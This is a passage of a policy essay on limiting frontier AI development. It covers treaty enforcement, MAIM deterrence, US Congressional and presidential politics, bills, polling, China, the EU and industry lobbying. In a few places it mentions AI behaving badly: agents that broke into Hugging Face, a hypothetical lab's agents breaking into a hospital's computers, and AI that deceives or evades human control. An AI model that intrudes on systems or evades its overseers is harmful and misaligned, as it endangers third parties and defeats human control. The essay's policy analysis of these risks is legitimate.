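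Even two governments that both fear superintelligence may race if they don't trust each other. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* compares this situation to a stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if he expects the other to desert him. Suppose each side gets 6 if both show restraint and 5 if it races alone. If its rival races, it gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing too. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when

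6q > 5q + 2 × (1 − q)

or when q is above two-thirds. Neither government wants to cheat, but each still has to be fairly confident about the other. Inspection is useful here as reassurance, and a government with nothing to hide has a reason to invite it.

Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit. Reporting and auditing would correspond to the declarations and inspections that chemical companies already accept. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September includes neither verification nor enforcement, according to War on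 the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

These are governments' payoffs, and a lab's can be quite different. A disaster would harm everyone, but the profit from a secret breakthrough would go mainly to the lab. Two governments could sincerely want restraint and still need inspectors, fines and prison terms to make their own companies comply.

### A council of two powers

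MIRI's draft would put the United States and China in charge of enforcement through the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries could persuade nearly all others to join the agreement, partly by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Other countries with significant power over AI development could later join the council.

Enforcement against countries that stay out would begin with export controls on AI chips and the equipment to make them. If a country or group appeared to be working toward superintelligence, members would use diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, Scher and colleagues would let members use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. In practice, this could mean a cyberattack or an air strike on a data centre.

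Governments can sanction a company directly by freezing its assets, stopping banks from dealing with it and refusing visas to its directors. *Article IX*, part of an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, suggests exploring whether deliberately developing superintelligence could count as a crime against humanity. That would let an international court try individual researchers. But the United States and China do not belong to the International Criminal Court, so this would have little effect where most of the researchers work.

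With only two members, the council could decide quickly, but either member could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if a member demands an inspection of a suspicious site, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. That rule would suit AI better in theory, although no member of the convention has ever demanded such an inspection.

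Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both China and the United States at present. China cannot accept giving outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and the United States has little reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. Checks on chips and electricity would avoid part of the Chinese objection because they don't require access to the weights. The American argument is weaker, since domestic regulation doesn't constrain foreign labs.

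Other countries might also refuse to let two rivals set rules for everyone. India and France both have AI industries and nuclear weapons, so a threat to bomb their data centres would be reckless and hard to believe. Even successful attacks can backfire. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear work and carried it out in secret.

A member could also leave the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A country with 100,000 H100s could complete a very large training run within that notice period, so an AI treaty would need a rule that inspectors stay or chips remain switched off until the withdrawal takes effect.

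Some parts of the agreement would have to change more often than a treaty can. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the details of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Compute thresholds could similarly go into a technical annex, so that officials could lower them without seeking US Senate approval for a new treaty each time.

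### Deterrence without an agreement

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different system in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now heads AI at Meta. They argue that any country close to controlling a superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, so those rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

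A rival could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, it could attack the power supply or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build large data centres away from cities. They also support controls on chips and model weights to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

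MAIM can affect a company without a treaty or a national statute. A lab whose data centre might become a military target would have trouble finding insurance and investors, and its own government would have a strong reason to keep it from provoking an attack. MAIM is also more realistic than MIRI's draft in one respect, because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other.

Deterrence works only if each side can tell when the other has gone too far. Unlike a missile launch, which is obvious, a training run that will produce a superintelligence may look much like one that won't. If the decisive advance is a new method, a rival might not notice it at all. The rival might also attack a harmless project by mistake.

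Sabotage may not achieve much either. A lab can keep copies of its model in several places and restart after a cyberattack, so the attacker would gain only a delay. Destroying the data centres would set the lab back further, but an air strike by one nuclear power on another could start a war. A government may doubt that its rival would take that risk, particularly over a system that doesn't exist yet.

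MAIM is also meant to deter a country from trying to dominate others. If two countries advanced at the same speed, neither might feel threatened enough to attack, and they could both reach an uncontrollable superintelligence at the same time.

Some research on races supports Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's prediction but suggests that the outcome they predict is unattractive. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions, beginning with a game in which each side chooses only once. In that game, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the stable outcome is mutual sabotage. Real governments choose repeatedly and can respond to restraint with restraint, so the one-shot result is less discouraging than it first appears.

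*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could reduce the danger of a preventive attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A promise would not be enough, because a later president could break it. Limits that foreign inspectors could check would be more convincing.

Like MAIM, MIRI's draft resorts to sabotage if everything else fails. The main difference is that members of MIRI's agreement would decide beforehand what counts as a violation and would have inspectors to check whether one had happened. A lab that kept its training runs below a published threshold would know it was not giving a rival power a reason to attack. Under MAIM as it stands, no company or government can be sure where that threshold is.

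## Whether governments are willing to impose a limit

As of early December 2026, no major government has proposed to stop AI development or to limit how capable models may become. Governments are more willing to require tests and reports, and most American voters prefer that too. President Trump is the biggest obstacle to binding limits in the United States, because he opposes them and can veto them.

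### President Trump's position

Trump has spoken on both sides of the question. In September he agreed that AI needs some regulation but didn't say what kind. In a speech in Shenzhen on 19 November, he rejected "globalist regulation" but also said of AI that "we have to watch it" and "we have to be careful", VOA reports. Neither remark led to a proposal, and his order of 2 June had already ruled out mandatory licensing.

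His officials have been less hands-off than he is in his speeches. They made Anthropic withdraw two models in June and had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. The administration will therefore restrict a particular model when it sees a security threat. It has shown no interest in a standing rule, which would slow every American lab even when officials saw no threat.

### The Congress elected in November

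Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Business Standard's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* reported the next day that they had won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats, with two races uncalled. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants much stricter AI rules, later put the totals at 56 Senate seats and at least 250 of the 435 House seats. The new members take office on 3 January 2027.

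Most major bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, the procedure that lets a minority block a vote. If the president vetoes a bill, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override him. On Wiblin's totals, the numbers are:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| Overcome a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 40 |
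| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

Supporters could win the votes of four Republican senators. Wiblin names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as leaders of the push for AI legislation. Overriding a veto would be much harder, since about a fifth of House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators would have to vote against their own president. Supporters would need another Republican vote for each Democrat who opposed the bill, and some Democrats probably would oppose one with 20-year prison terms.

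Trump told reporters after the election, "I have the power of the veto." He also told Politico that he didn't want to spend two years "vetoing everything", according to WHYY's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep*. No federal statute limiting AI can take effect before his term ends in January 2029 unless he changes his mind or Congress overrides him.

AI isn't at the top of the Democrats' agenda either. After the election, Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, named three priorities: lowering the cost of living, cleaning up corruption and checking Trump's conduct at home and abroad (Murray and Miranda, *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises*). Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing against Republicans, though he has an interest in ranking it high.

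A few Democrats want to move faster. In late November Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and wrote that this "can't wait until 2027". Congress almost certainly won't act before then. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that the Sanders–Casar bill is still in committee in both chambers. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by 3 January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

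### Ways around a veto

Wiblin suggests that Congress start with measures that both parties already like, such as whistleblower protections, compulsory incident reports and tighter chip export controls. Congress could also put AI provisions into bills that the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. Senators could question or reject his nominees, and committees could make lab employees testify under oath about which models their labs are training and with how much compute.

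Most of these proposals would produce information or security rather than a limit, but one would set a conditional limit on training. Wiblin thinks the Chinese government may be stealing model weights from American labs, and he suggests that Congress make labs fix this before they train more powerful models. Republicans who oppose a pause might still vote for this because its purpose is to keep American technology from China. However, a lab could lift the limit by improving its security, even if its next model were dangerous in other ways.

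The defence bill is a more promising vehicle than it may seem. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him within ten days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Members of his own party were willing to defy him over military pay and equipment. They would be less willing to do so if leaders attached a controversial AI provision. Negotiators also usually drop such provisions before the final vote.

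### Testing bills and limiting bills

The best-known bipartisan bill on frontier AI is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarizes legislation, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. The department would run classified tests, including attempts to get around each model's safeguards.

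A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. That is about 0.7% of annual revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion. The prohibition would apply only to developers that refused, so a lab that took part could fail every test and still release its model. It also would not cover a lab's internal use, because "deploy" means giving access to somebody outside the company.

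The bill could lead to a limit later. The energy secretary would have to recommend to Congress within 360 days how to oversee advanced AI, and the options include licensing and even nationalization. The bill defines superintelligence more narrowly than usual, requiring long-term autonomy and the potential to escape human control by modifying itself, in addition to superhuman ability. It uses this definition only to set what the department would study, not to prohibit anything.

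Among the bills before Congress, Sanders–Casar would stop development above a threshold, and Hawley–Blumenthal would require labs to submit to tests. The kill-switch bill introduced in July falls between them because it would let officials interrupt a dangerous system but would not set a level at which labs had to stop. A 2025 bill from the Republican senator Chuck Grassley would protect AI employees who report dangers. A senator could vote for all the milder bills while opposing any limit on training, so support for them does not establish support for a ceiling.

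### Attempts to override the states

Some Republicans have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. Such an order can't cancel a state law by itself, because only Congress or a court can do that.

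A state can limit AI research without the president's approval. Wiblin wants California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, to act until Congress can. California's current law requires disclosure. A state ban on large training runs would probably move those runs to data centres in Texas or Arizona. The state could restrict more research by regulating what companies do at their Californian offices, where much of it takes place. But any such law would attract an immediate federal lawsuit and give Congress a new reason to pass the override it has so far rejected.

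### What American voters want

Polls consistently find that Americans think AI is moving too fast. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults conducted between 24 and 28 September, 64% of adults and 54% of Republicans said so, according to Labow (2026) in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Only 8% said development was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half said that about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Thirty-one percent approved of Trump's handling of AI.

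Campaigners often quote a different figure, that 80% of Americans want safety rules even if they slow AI down. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes the Gallup survey behind this figure. Respondents chose between maintaining "rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, and developing those capabilities as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Only 9% chose faster development.

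This is weak evidence of support for limits on research. Someone who only wanted companies to protect medical records would also have chosen the rules, and Vigers and Lall say Gallup didn't ask which rules people had in mind. "Maintain" suggests keeping existing rules, not adding a ban. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Gallup collected the answers in spring 2025, before any of the incidents of 2026.

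A better test offers people a ban and a milder policy side by side. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) did this with 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The ban would have covered systems more powerful than today's. The milder policy, mandatory standards, would have made companies guard against extreme risks, such as AI that helps make bioweapons or evades human control.

| Choice offered | Result |
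|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% to 21% for standards |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |
| Required review or voluntary review | 65% to 22% for required review |

The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its wording deserves some suspicion, but it had little reason to make the ban look less popular than it was. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but that very few wanted to stop it. It was based on a poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September, after the breach of Hugging Face.

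Other surveys find much more support for stopping. A report from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized the 2023 call for a pause, found just under two-thirds of adults in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe. Most of the difference is probably due to the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's survey asked respondents to choose between a ban and standards that promised to deal with the same dangers.

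In the same survey, 82% agreed that a company should have to prove it can control smarter-than-human AI before building it. Read literally, this is a limit short of superintelligence. But people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and the question didn't mention any drawbacks of such a rule. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters that did mention one drawback. A majority preferred stricter regulation even if the lead in AI might go to China.

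So the policy with clear majority support is to let labs proceed only if they meet a strict standard. Nobody seems to have asked voters what should happen if no lab can meet it for years. A politician who cited these polls to defend a long halt could find that many supporters of the standard had expected labs to meet it.

### Votes on data centres

In November, American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres and passed about 33 that restrict them, according to Landes. The main reasons were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so people who voted for the restrictions may have no opinion about superintelligence.

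Opposition to data centres overlaps somewhat with support for rules on AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% of voters would ban a local data centre if no AI-specific rules applied to it. Support for a ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards for safety, transparency and workers. About a fifth of voters therefore seem to care about the rules on AI as well as the building. Local bans can also delay new computing capacity, which slows every lab a little. But they don't cap the size of a training run, and a developer that is refused in one county can apply in another.

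### China and the Shenzhen meeting

China's leaders talk about AI safety more readily than Trump does. On 19 November Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi had told the Communist Party's leadership in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks, and his premier proposed a world organization for AI cooperation in July 2025.

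None of these statements includes an offer to slow development. In August 2025 the Chinese government set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Beijing also objects when others try to slow China down. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries protested. Keeping AI under human control could in principle require a limit on capability, but the phrase does not commit China to anything an inspector could check.

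At their September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a series of meetings about AI's risks and benefits, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and to set up a separate channel for incidents. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, officials in Washington could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack, which might prevent retaliation. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was useful in a crisis but didn't limit either side's missiles.

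Xi and Trump announced no limit on AI development at their Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. China said the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had also reached their unwritten understanding about human involvement in military decisions there, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This understanding covers more than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns how armies use AI, so a lab in either country could train a superintelligence without violating it.

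Trump and Xi's meetings give them chances to go further. They met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, and chips are one of the main disputes. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the newspaper that both sides might prefer to start with something easier, such as farm trade.

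### Britain, the EU and the middle powers

Britain has proposed a compact on AI for the G20. The G20 works by consensus and the United States is this year's host, so Trump could keep a binding limit out of any text. At home, the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but more than two years later the government has not put a bill before Parliament.

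The EU has the strongest law in force but is moving to relax parts of it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by more than a year, while keeping the main duties on frontier models. The EU is also trying to catch up in frontier AI. In February 2025 it announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. A government that is paying for such centres has a reason to oppose a low compute threshold, unless the threshold also applies to the leading American and Chinese developers.

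Middle powers have called for an international AI agency, which makes sense because they would share the danger without having a leading lab. However, an agency could inspect the leading labs only if Washington or Beijing let it in, whereas middle powers could jointly set conditions on access to their markets without either government's permission.

### Election money, the labs and the stock market

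Industry money has mostly gone to opponents of strict rules. Leading the Future, a political group that wants one light national framework in place of state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its main funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

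This kind of spending can work. Cryptocurrency companies and investors spent over $130 million on the 2024 elections, and in July 2025 Congress passed a law on digital currencies that most of them wanted. But few voters had strong feelings about cryptocurrency, while most already distrust AI. Money may therefore be more useful for weakening the details of an AI bill, which few voters follow, than for defeating it openly. Opponents of limits also lost a powerful advocate when Jensen Huang, who had discussed the "hoax" with Trump, abruptly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive before the Shenzhen summit.

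The labs' requests for regulation weaken the argument that it would destroy the industry. A Republican senator can now say that Amodei himself wants officials to be able to block a training run. But the labs are asking for requirements they expect to meet. If Congress seriously considered a limit they could not exceed for ten years, some of them would probably oppose it.

Financial markets give politicians another reason to hesitate. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates how much growth depended on AI, because without the boom, lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would have encouraged other investment. Share prices are a more direct worry. The seven largest American technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500 in 2025. If a halt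 cut their value in half, the index would fall by about a sixth, and so would many pensions.

The effect on share prices would depend on what the limit covered. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced a six-week delay, and a company could keep selling its existing models during a halt on training. Chipmakers and data-centre builders would lose more because their value depends on future expansion. If AI shares had already crashed for some other reason, a limit would cause less further loss. But a crash might also convince legislators that AI had been overhyped and no longer needed a limit.

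### How quickly a disaster can produce a law

The incidents of 2026 seem to have changed views in Congress more than public opinion. In February, before the breach of Hugging Face, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* found that 63% thought so. AP-NORC's figure in September was 64%. The two polls offered slightly different answer choices, but they show no sign of a large shift. Wiblin thinks the breach and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did more than almost anything else to build support in Congress. He guesses that it would take something at least as shocking to change Trump's mind or produce a majority that could override him.

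American drug law shows how fast this can happen. In June 1933 a senator introduced a bill to strengthen the weak drug law of 1906, but it made little progress for four years. In autumn 1937 a company in Tennessee sold a liquid antibiotic, Elixir Sulfanilamide, without testing whether it was toxic. The solvent was diethylene glycol, a poison, and it killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The 1906 law didn't require safety tests, and officials could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. In June 1938, about eight months after the first deaths, President Roosevelt signed a new law that required companies to show the government that a new drug was safe before selling it.

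Congress could act that quickly partly because it already had a bill. For a similar reason, Wiblin urges people to draft good AI legislation before the next incident. He expects the public to be furious afterwards and the slogan to be "ban superintelligence". Legislators who had never studied the subject would then choose among whatever bills were available. If the only strong bill still had the Sanders–Casar bill's loose wording about systems that "deceive", they might soon have to amend it.

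The drug bill was also easier to pass because everyone could see who had died and why, and because it left chemists free to invent new medicines. The agents that broke into Hugging Face killed nobody, and five months later Congress still hasn't passed a law in response. An AI disaster with many deaths would put far more pressure on the president, but people might disagree about whether the model, its user or a careless company had caused it. Even if the president signed a bill eight months after such a disaster, models would by then be able to complete tasks four times as long, assuming that length keeps doubling every four months.
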